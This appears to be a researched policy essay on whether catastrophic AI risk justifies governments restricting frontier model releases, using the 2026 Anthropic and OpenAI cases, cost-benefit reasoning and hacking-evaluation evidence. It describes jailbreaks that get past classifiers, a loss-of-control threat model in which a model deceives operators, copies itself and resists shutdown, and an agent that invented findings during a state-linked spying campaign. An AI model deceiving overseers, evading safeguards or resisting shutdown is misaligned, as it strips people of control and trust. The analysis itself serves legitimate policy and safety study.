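# Whether catastrophic-risk arguments justify national restrictions on releasing frontier AI models

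## How has a government restricted the release of an AI model?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models at a given time. Until June 2026, the American companies that build such models largely decided for themselves when a model was ready and who could use it. That month, the US government intervened twice. It first used export controls to force two of Anthropic's models offline. Export controls are legal rules that require a government licence before certain goods, software or technology reach foreign persons. Two weeks later, the government had a rival company, OpenAI, hold back the public launch of its next model. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), called the use of export controls unprecedented.

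Both restrictions ended within a month. They are relevant to an older argument that a state may stop a company from releasing an AI model that poses a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a chance of very large and possibly irreversible harm, such as mass deaths or the failure of critical infrastructure.

### Forms of release

Training produces a very large set of numbers, the model's weights, and anyone who has the weights can run the model. A developer usually runs a new model in-house first, which is called internal deployment. Release begins when the developer lets outsiders use the model. A state's options then depend mostly on where the weights end up.

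Developers sometimes release a model only to chosen partners. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that the company withheld the model because it was so good at finding flaws in software that the industry needed time to prepare. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to organisations that defend important software. Some access was through Amazon's cloud business, and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) describes an allow-list of organisations that could use the model. A government can control such a list directly by approving names, removing them, or excluding whole classes of recipient.

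Nearly anyone with an account can use a public online service. The user sends a prompt, and a computer run by the developer or a cloud company generates the answer and sends back only that. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that such a user never sees the weights or the source code. The developer therefore keeps control after launch. It can tighten the model's safeguards, drop a customer or switch off the service, and a state with authority over the developer can order it to do any of these things.

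Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, neither the developer nor any government can recall the copies, and protections that run on the developer's servers do not apply to them. A state can forbid publication beforehand and can later punish companies on its territory for hosting or using the model, but it cannot reach copies abroad. The restrictions in the 2026 cases were the easiest kind to carry out because the models all ran as online services under companies subject to US law.

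### Safeguards and jailbreaks

A company that runs a model as a service can put safeguards between the model and its users. Anthropic used several for Claude Fable 5, the public model at the centre of the June case. It trained the model to decline dangerous requests. It also ran classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange for signs of misuse in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities by collecting its answers. When a classifier flags an exchange, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic's launch post said this affected fewer than 5% of sessions. The company also required customer traffic to be kept for 30 days so that its staff could look for attacks spread over many requests.

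Attackers and defenders often ask for the same thing, which makes it hard to decide what to block. A request to build a chain of software exploits is plainly dangerous, but a request to find vulnerabilities in a piece of code might come from a thief or from the engineer responsible for fixing it. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block both kinds of request, plus what it calls a safety margin of requests that are probably harmless. A wider margin lets fewer dangerous requests through but refuses more ordinary users.

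A jailbreak gets past these measures, typically by wording a prompt so that the classifiers miss its purpose. Anthropic, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), calls a jailbreak minor if it gets the user only into the safety margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, while a universal jailbreak, the kind developers fear most, unlocks a whole class of them. Before launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty (a scheme that pays people for flaws they report) without finding a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short first test. Anthropic said at the time that probably nobody could rule out such jailbreaks completely. It aimed to make them slow and expensive enough that it could catch an attacker first.

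### The restriction of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On Tuesday, June 9, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 went to the general public with the safeguards just described. Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, went to the Glasswing partners. A source close to the company said that Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times beforehand and had received no objection, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

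On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report by its own researchers. The researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit one. At least five other companies called officials that night and the next morning. The seriousness of the finding is still disputed. Anthropic maintained that weaker models on the market could do the same, while officials spoke of a threat to national security.

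Accounts of Friday, June 12 also differ. Axios reported that officials talked with Anthropic for hours, trying to get it to withdraw the model. A source at the company said it got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, blamed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) includes Sacks's claim that the administration asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and acted reluctantly after he refused.

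In a letter to Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to Bloomberg's account of the letter, carried in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He cited export rules aimed at military intelligence use by adversaries, but lawyers disagree about whether those rules cover access to an online model. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

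The order did not bar Americans from using either model, but they lost access too. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, and the order took effect immediately, so the company switched both models off for everyone. Users had lost Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., less than five hours after the letter arrived. The ban extended to internal deployment because it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, as the company noted that night in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's other models stayed available.

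Access came back in stages. In a second letter, dated June 26, Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex, including their foreign staff, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. He kept the right to change the list at any time, and Fable 5 stayed under the ban, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). The version with fewer safeguards came back first, but only to a short list of known organisations, which a government can check, unlike the general public.

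On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and on July 1 Fable 5 returned to users worldwide. Bove described the outcome as a return to the situation before the order, but this was not yet true of Mythos 5. Anthropic had been extending Glasswing to organisations in more than fifteen countries before June, yet on July 9 Quartz (2026) still described Mythos 5 as open only to a narrow set of American organisations.

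### What Anthropic changed and promised

Anthropic's one technical change was to train a new classifier, working with the government, to target the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says this blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but the classifier also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often. According to the company, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body for AI, examined both the new safeguards and those in place when the order went out, and found both extraordinarily strong.

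Anthropic's promises went well beyond the repair. If a future model materially advances capabilities relevant to national security, Anthropic will give government partners early access to the model and its safeguards so they can run their own tests before a broad release. It will notify officials when it finds significant jailbreaks or patterns of misuse. It will also set aside staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary security standard shared by all frontier developers.

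Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for rating jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, because neither companies nor governments had an agreed measure of when a jailbreak calls for action. The draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many different offensive tasks it works for, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to obtain. A jailbreak that yields only what weaker models already provide would score low on the first criterion, even if it were easy to use.

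Lutnick's letter ending the controls set conditions. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, who saw the letter for Reuters, reported that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic failed to keep its commitments.

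### The limited release of GPT-5.6

Before OpenAI launched its next model, GPT-5.6, the White House offices of the National Cyber Director and of Science and Technology Policy asked it to start with a small set of partners. OpenAI had by then been showing the model to officials for about a month. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model in advance. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Two weeks earlier, an administration official had told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration. Both remarks used a rival company's product as the standard, but neither included a test for whether a model had reached that level.

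OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it opened a preview to around 20 companies. It is not entirely clear who chose them. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) refers to partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government approved them, and The Next Web (2026), drawing on Bloomberg, reports that it did so customer by customer. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, seemed to confirm that the government chose the companies when he wrote that he accepted extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers", as quoted in Reuters' *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*.

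In its post, OpenAI objected that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from developers, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. The company complied as the quickest way to a broad launch, while the administration worked out a testing framework under a June 2 executive order that had set up only voluntary review. There was no licence requirement behind the request to OpenAI either, but refusing would have looked risky after what had happened to Anthropic. One person told Axios that the Anthropic letter had created "a de-facto licensing regime". Fear may not fully explain OpenAI's compliance, since the company was already working with officials on the launch before Anthropic's models became unavailable.

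CAISI tested the model during the preview, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. According to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026), Altman later said that officials had raised concerns, that the company had resolved them, and that it had made many changes during the talks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) revealed the administration's approval on July 7, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, thirteen days after the preview began.

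### What a justification would have to show

On the night it shut its models down, Anthropic said that a government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent statutory process grounded in technical facts. It also said that this order was wrong. These positions are consistent, because a real risk may still not justify this government's order on this evidence.

The question is whether the danger of an AI-caused catastrophe justifies a state in blocking, delaying, withdrawing or narrowing the release of a particular model, given what officials know about that model when they act. The answer depends partly on marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people could already do with other models and tools, and partly on the limits of one country's reach. When the controls ended, Isaac Harris of the Frontier Security Institute, a nonprofit, told Thomas and colleagues that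 it was still unclear how the US government would treat equally dangerous Chinese models with fewer guardrails. A restriction that lowers the risk may still do more harm than good, or be stricter than necessary.

The government did not itself argue in June that catastrophic risk justified the restrictions, so anyone defending them on that ground has to supply most of the argument. Lutnick gave no reason in his first letter, and the request to OpenAI cited security concerns. Officials came closest to making that argument publicly on June 30, the day the controls ended, when CIA Director John Ratcliffe compared the capabilities of the most advanced models to nuclear weapons, as reported by Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

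## How does the argument from catastrophic risk to restriction work?

Anyone who argues from a danger like the one Ratcliffe described to a restriction on a particular model has to defend several premises:

1. A frontier model can enable very large harm.
2. Its safeguards will sometimes fail.
3. The developer would not bear most of the resulting loss.
4. The release may be impossible to undo.
5. The state can prevent the harm by restricting the release, at an acceptable cost.
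6. A state should prevent very large harm when it can do so at an acceptable cost.

If all six hold, the state should restrict the release.

Most of these premises are empirical. Tests and incidents provide evidence of what a model can do and how often its safeguards fail. Who would bear the losses from a disaster, whether anyone could recall the model and whether a restriction would work are also factual questions, even if they are hard to answer. The duty to prevent harm is a moral premise. So is any judgement about how much of a burden a restriction may impose, since most of the people who lose a useful tool would never have misused it.

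The premise about safeguards matters because developers now release models that they would consider too dangerous without safeguards. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* points out that Anthropic had judged Mythos 5 too great a cyber risk for public release. If users can easily get past Fable 5's safeguards, they have something close to the model that Anthropic withheld.

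Whether a company can be left to decide on a release depends on who bears the loss. The company collects the revenue but can lose no more than it owns, while other people could lose far more in a disaster. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, expects company leaders to see enormous personal reward in pressing on even where this is risky for the world, and to lobby against restraint. Companies' safety policies do little to answer this worry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve developers' policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Some measured their risk relative to competitors, which could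 let standards slip across the industry. The scores cover only written policies, and a company may be more careful in practice.

The argument favors acting before any harm appears because the release of a model, or the harm it causes, may be irreversible. In most industries, regulators learn from accidents, but Stelling and colleagues note that this works badly where one accident could be global or permanent. Barnett classes the release of a "catastrophically dangerous" model as almost impossible to reverse, referring mainly to the release or theft of its weights. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk. The premise is weaker for an online service because the state can reverse the release, though it can't undo an attack carried out while the service was running.

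### Four dangers

Two days before the order against Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the US government have the power to block or reverse model releases. He limited that power to four risks: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it. The argument for restricting a release fits some of these risks much better than others.

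The argument fits cyberattack well. An attacker outside the company needs access to the model, so denying access takes away the tool. Delaying release also gives defenders time to repair software. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in the first weeks of Project Glasswing, and that the defenders' bottleneck moved from finding flaws to patching them. The losses could be enormous if an attack brought down a power grid or a payment system, but engineers can eventually restore much of what a cyberattack breaks. However, defenders want the same tool, and a restriction that does not exempt them slows the repairs that justify the delay.

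Biological weapons increase the potential loss and strengthen the case for acting early. Amodei says that truly severe biological risks may be much harder to manage than cyber risks, because attackers have a strong advantage over defenders and the catastrophe may be worse. Protecting a population also takes longer than patching software. Here too the danger comes from outsiders who use the model, so restricting access addresses it directly. But a short delay achieves less unless somebody uses it to improve the safeguards or close another route to a weapon. One such route is the mail-order supply of synthetic DNA, and AI company chiefs have signed an open letter calling for suppliers to screen orders.

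With loss of control, the danger comes from the system itself, and the developer runs it first. A model could deceive its operators or copy itself to other machines during internal deployment, before release. Release adds to the risk because more copies run in more places, under people who watch them less closely. Barnett treats the release of a dangerous model that can run autonomously, acquire computing power and resist shutdown as a separate and especially grave case. A government could reduce the risk by blocking such a release, but the model would still be running at the company. Stelling and colleagues found that developers' planned measures against loss of control were vastly underdeveloped and often amounted to descriptions of open research.

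The argument for restricting release is weakest when the risk comes from AI that speeds up AI research. The concern is that AI systems could eventually design their own successors (recursive self-improvement), and that small faults in today's models could compound over generations until people lose control. Anthropic says this has not happened and is not inevitable. But it reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. It also reports that a typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though it says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI, which Anthropic suspects was also somewhat high. The poll took place before Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, so a ban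 on releasing the model would not have prevented any of this acceleration.

Outsiders can also use a released model for AI research, and Anthropic built limits into Fable 5 to stop it from helping develop frontier language models. Critics suspected that the company wanted to avoid helping competitors. Restricting a release limits AI research by everyone except the developer, so a state that wanted to limit the developer's own research would have to regulate internal deployment or training. The June order affected internal use at Anthropic only because the company employs foreigners.

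### The basic test

Suppose the premises hold for some model. A government still has to decide whether the danger is large enough to justify the cost, and the simplest way is to compare expected values. Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe that the release adds, *L* the loss if the catastrophe happens, and *C* the cost of the restriction. The state should restrict the release if

*p* × *L* > *C*.

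In an example with invented figures, a release adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $100 billion loss, so removing that chance is worth $100 million. An 18-day restriction, about as long as Fable 5 was offline, costs $60 million in lost revenue, lost work and other harm. The restriction is justified because its benefit exceeds its cost by $40 million. It would break even if the added chance were 6 in 10,000, which is $60 million divided by $100 billion. If the chance were 1 in 10,000, the restriction would be worth only $10 million, well below its cost.

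The calculation assumes that the restriction removes all of the added chance. If people could do half the damage with another model anyway, the added chance is half as large, the benefit drops to $50 million, and the same restriction is no longer justified.

If the 1 in 1,000 chance is spread evenly over a year, about a twentieth of it falls within any 18 days. Avoiding that share of the risk is worth roughly $5 million, so a restriction that only postpones the release by 18 days doesn't justify its $60 million cost. It is worthwhile only if someone uses that time to remove most of the danger for the rest of the year, for example by training a better classifier. The case for a short restriction therefore depends heavily on what the developer and the government do while it lasts.

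*L* has to cover deaths as well as money, so whoever calculates it must put a value on lives. If *L* is large enough, almost any restriction passes the test. With *L* at $1,000 trillion, again an invented figure, the $60 million restriction breaks even if releasing the model adds 6 in 100 million to the probability of a catastrophe. Nobody can tell whether a release adds more or less than that, so the result then depends entirely on a guessed number.

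### Whether anyone knows the probability

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that this problem disqualifies estimates of AI-caused extinction from policymaking. They ask how a forecaster could justify such an estimate to a sceptic. An insurer can point to past accidents among similar drivers, but no past event resembles extinction by AI. An astronomer can calculate the risk from large asteroids by combining physics with records of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of how technology and government will develop.

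Estimates of the risk therefore depend on the forecaster's judgement, which varies enormously. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting events) tried to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The experts' upper quartile was 12%, at least a hundred times the superforecasters' lower quartile.

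A forecaster could exaggerate the risk of rare disasters for a whole career and still have a good track record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never reports a probability below 1% and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Under two common scoring rules, being 95% sure that the better forecaster would score higher would take around a hundred million forecasts (the logarithmic score) or about a trillion (the Brier score). Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that people who worry about AI are more likely to take up forecasting it, which would push the estimates upwards.

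They also make the moral objection that the state in a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They give the example of restrictions on openly released models, under which people who would benefit from the models must give them up because of a speculative future risk. They advise governments to reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that would do some good even if the risk turned out to be negligible.

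A reader replied on AI Snake Oil, as the newsletter was then called, that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or, as they also claim, that restrictions would probably increase the danger. On this argument, policies should work whether the risk is high or low. Narayanan and Kapoor had partly anticipated this objection by placing the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom. That is a defensible moral position, but it does not follow from the unreliability of forecasts. Someone who thinks that exposing strangers to a risk of catastrophe also needs justifying will place the burden elsewhere.

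Defenders of forecasting add that policymakers who refuse to use numbers still rely on a guess, because calling a risk "negligible" is also a probability estimate, but a vaguer one. Stating numbers at least lets people see where they disagree and what new evidence would change their minds.

Lohn (2026) takes a middle position in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*. He agrees that a single probability is misleading, because the uncertainty about AI comes mostly from ignorance rather than chance. He proposes that experts report three numbers that add up to one: how much evidence they have for a catastrophe, how much they have against it, and how much they do not know. An expert who reports 0.25, 0.75 and 0 has a lot of evidence, most of it pointing to safety, while one who reports 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996 knows almost nothing. Both would give a probability of 25%, because a quarter of the evidence each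 has points to catastrophe. But the first expert has grounds for thinking a catastrophe mostly implausible, and the second has hardly any grounds for ruling one out. For a government, the second answer is a better reason to pay for tests than to impose a long ban.

The dispute is mainly about extinction, but a government can restrict a release to prevent lesser harms. Lohn notes that cyber intrusions are common enough for analysts to collect statistics and trace how attacks unfold. Estimates of the probability of a major AI-assisted cyberattack will still be rough, but they can draw on this evidence. Such estimates are least reliable for loss of control, where restricting a release also does less good. So Narayanan and Kapoor's objection weakens the case for halting AI development more than the case for briefly restricting a model shown to help hackers.

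In the test, *p* is the amount that one release adds to the probability that AI destroys humanity by 2100. None of the tournament's participants estimated *p*, and even a perfect forecast of extinction would not supply it, because that forecast covers every model that anyone will build by then. A reader of the original essay pointed out that policymakers need to know what an intervention would change.

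### Precaution and its price

When no probability estimate is reliable, a government can fall back on the precautionary principle, the idea that it should guard against serious harm without waiting for proof. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, distinguishes weaker and stronger forms. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against threats of serious or irreversible damage. At the Wingspread meeting in 1998, a group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists went further and placed the burden of proof on whoever proposes the risky activity.

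The Rio version would let a state restrict an AI model before anyone had proved that it could cause a catastrophe. But it permits only cost-effective measures, so the state would still have to compare costs and benefits. Under the Wingspread version, the developer would have to show that the model was safe. No developer can currently rule out jailbreaks, so on a strict reading none could release a frontier model.

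Sunstein, a law professor, objects that the strong version of the precautionary principle gives no guidance, because every option carries some risk, including regulation. Withholding a model that finds software flaws may leave a hospital's systems vulnerable to attack. Delaying a model that helps with medical research may lead to deaths that nobody traces to the delay. A state that must avoid any step that might cause serious harm can neither permit the model's release nor restrict it. Sunstein thinks the principle seems useful only because people look at some risks and ignore others. They feel losses more sharply than missed gains, and they dwell on how bad an outcome would be while forgetting how unlikely it is. He makes the same case at book length in *Laws of Fear* (2005).

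The objection defeats a rule against every risky act, but it does not show that states should wait for certainty before regulating. Sunstein accepts that even a low risk may justify regulation, as when governments spend heavily to prevent terrorist attacks. *Cost-Benefit Analysis Versus the Precautionary Principle*, a review of his book, finds merit in his criticism but argues that his proposed alternatives leave the problems of cost-benefit analysis unsolved.

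A narrower precautionary argument, based on which mistake a government could still correct, holds when the harms on both sides are uncertain. A government can lift a restriction after 18 days, but it cannot recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. That favours a brief delay before an open-weight release while someone tests the model. It gives less support to taking down an online service, which the government could still do later, and almost none to a restriction with no end date.

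### Restricting a release and halting development

Many of the people who warn most loudly about AI want something other than a national ban on particular releases. A government that restricts a release controls who may use a finished model, but to halt development it would have to stop companies from training more capable ones. A person can consistently support either policy without the other, so someone who signed a call to slow AI down does not necessarily support an order like the one in June.

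Amodei comes closest to supporting the power the government used. He compares frontier models to aircraft, which a regulator can ground until they pass safety tests, and wants legal protection against political favouritism in how officials use that power. He says stricter measures may become necessary if models come to resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that the proposals went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to lock in its own dominance. A company's interest in a rule is a reason to look for support from people who would gain nothing from it, though the company's argument may still be right.

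Days before Amodei's essay, his company, Anthropic, published *When AI builds itself*, in which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark describe three futures: progress stalls, AI speeds up research while people still direct it, or AI systems build their own successors. They think the evidence points towards the second. They want the world to have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, and say that Anthropic would expect to join a pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. If one company stopped alone, the main effect would be to change who was in front. The same reasoning applies to a country, so their essay gives only weak support for a national restriction.

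In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not yet ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many signatories, told Fortune (2026) that "they don't want a pause". By September, Amodei was calling on developers to slow down until safety work and independent oversight could catch up. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the idea but did not help work out the details. Policymakers' reactions were mixed, according to White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*.

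Barnett explains why people who fear loss of control want to intervene before release. He counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause catastrophic harm directly, if it could substantially help to build one that would, or if someone could modify it to do either. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, which inspectors can find, but running it may take only a few. The developer also cannot prove to a rival state that it has deleted every copy of a finished model, partly because ordinary training leaves copies on many machines. A government that waits until release has therefore missed the easiest time to act.

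Barnett describes a regime in which states would prohibit training runs above a set amount of computing power and check one another's compliance. For now, he asks governments only to track chips, keep chip production concentrated and monitor what models can do, so that they could still restrain development if they later decided to. He admits that nobody knows where the point of no return lies, and concludes that governments should prepare early. This is a precautionary argument, but Sunstein's objection applies less strongly to it because the measures are much less burdensome than a halt.

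Other campaigners would go further. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 Statement on Superintelligence called for a ban on developing AI that far surpasses human abilities until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. PauseAI wants a treaty to pause training worldwide, because it does not expect any country or company to give up its competitive position alone for long. More than 60 civil society organisations and experts have called for a global moratorium on frontier AI (Business and Human Rights Centre, *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*). The *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (2026) makes a more limited demand, that no government permit fully automated recursive self-improvement without the means to monitor and, if necessary, halt it. A single state could adopt that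 rule, but it would have to enforce it inside laboratories.

None of the international proposals is close to taking effect. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) drafted legal prohibitions and a verification system that they believe would work technically if states adopted it today, but they concede that the political will does not exist. One expert cited in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought that even a slowdown could be harder to negotiate than Cold War nuclear arms treaties.

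## What evidence is there that current models could cause a catastrophe?

The argument for restricting a release depends on a frontier model being able to enable very large harm. No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe, so the evidence is indirect. Much of it comes from tests in artificial settings, and the rest from smaller attacks and from accidents during testing. There is far more evidence on cyberattacks than on biological weapons. People draw opposite conclusions about loss of control from the same events.

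### Tests of hacking ability

Anthropic published detailed results for Mythos Preview, the model it withheld from the public in April. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, report that it could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. They put a program and its source code on an isolated machine, asked the model to find a vulnerability, and left it to work. In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, it found a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker crash machines remotely. They ran the model on OpenBSD a thousand times, for under $20,000 in total. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to look overnight for a way to take control of a machine remotely, and by morning they had working code for the attack.

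Earlier models could find software flaws but were poor at exploiting them. Claude Opus 4.6 turned flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment. Anthropic had not trained it specifically to write exploits, and Carlini and colleagues attribute the skill to general improvements in coding and reasoning. If they are right, other companies' models will acquire it too.

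The Firefox test left out the browser's sandbox and other defences, so an attacker would still have to get past them. Outsiders could not check most of the findings, because over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched and Anthropic kept the details secret. But Anthropic hired security contractors to review 198 of the model's reports, and they agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases.

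The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model independently. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, found that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could do before April 2025. AISI also ran the model on "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to fully take over and would occupy a human expert for about 20 hours. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. It got stuck on a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on technology that controls industrial equipment. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of the model finished the corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

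These networks were easier targets than most real ones. The model started with network access, nobody was defending the networks, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one. To cause a catastrophe, an attacker would have to get into something like a power grid, stay there while defenders responded, and do damage that engineers could not quickly repair. None of the tests covered that whole sequence.

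Performance has risen quickly, however. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that the best public models could complete more than half of a simulated corporate attack, on which they had made almost no progress eighteen months earlier. According to the summary of the Centre's figures in *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), the best early-2026 model completed nearly six times as many steps as the best model of eighteen months earlier, and a full attempt cost about £65. No public model finished the attack, and the models' activity was fairly easy to detect. Mythos Preview, which was not public, finished AISI's version of the attack in April 2026.

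AISI also estimates the longest hacking task that models can complete at least 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend too. The estimate is rough because AISI has only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so AISI can no longer use these tests to find its limit.

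In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, a model whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI was about to release publicly (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). They asked it to write exploits for 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. They also tested it on The Last Ones.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
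|---|---|---|
| Exploit tasks with the most severe outcome (running any code on the target) | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on the simulated network | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete takeovers of the network | 1 of 10 | 6 or 7 of 10 |

Kimi K3 was clearly weaker, but it once completely took over a small, badly defended network by itself, and anyone could soon download it. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, while Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. Ordinary users of the closed models would face those safeguards, so the practical difference between the models is smaller than it appears in the table.

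### Attacks by real hackers

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group had used its coding agent to run a spying campaign. It attributed the group to the Chinese state with high confidence. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the operators deceived the model into believing it was doing defensive security testing, and that it then did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, from finding weaknesses to sorting stolen data. The campaign targeted about thirty organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government, and got into only a small number. The model exaggerated some findings and invented others, so people had to check its work. Most of the hacking tools were ordinary open-source ones. The operation was new in how much of it ran without people, but its purpose was to steal information, not to destroy anything.

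Reported attacks have multiplied since. The website *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) had counted 289 by November 17, 2026, including 177 from that year and 80 from 2025. AI only assisted a human in most of them, but it worked semi-autonomously in 67 and ran the attack on its own in 25. Because the count relies on published reports, some of the increase may reflect closer attention. The site found only one independent publisher for 201 of the attacks.

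In November, Switzerland confirmed the country's first five cyberattacks using AI agents. Four succeeded, including two against critical infrastructure (The Hacker News, *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators*, 2026). In December, the FBI warned that hackers were using AI agents to automate attacks on government, police and critical infrastructure around the world (The Hacker News, *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government*, 2026). But cutting off a country's electricity would take much more than breaking into an operator's computers.

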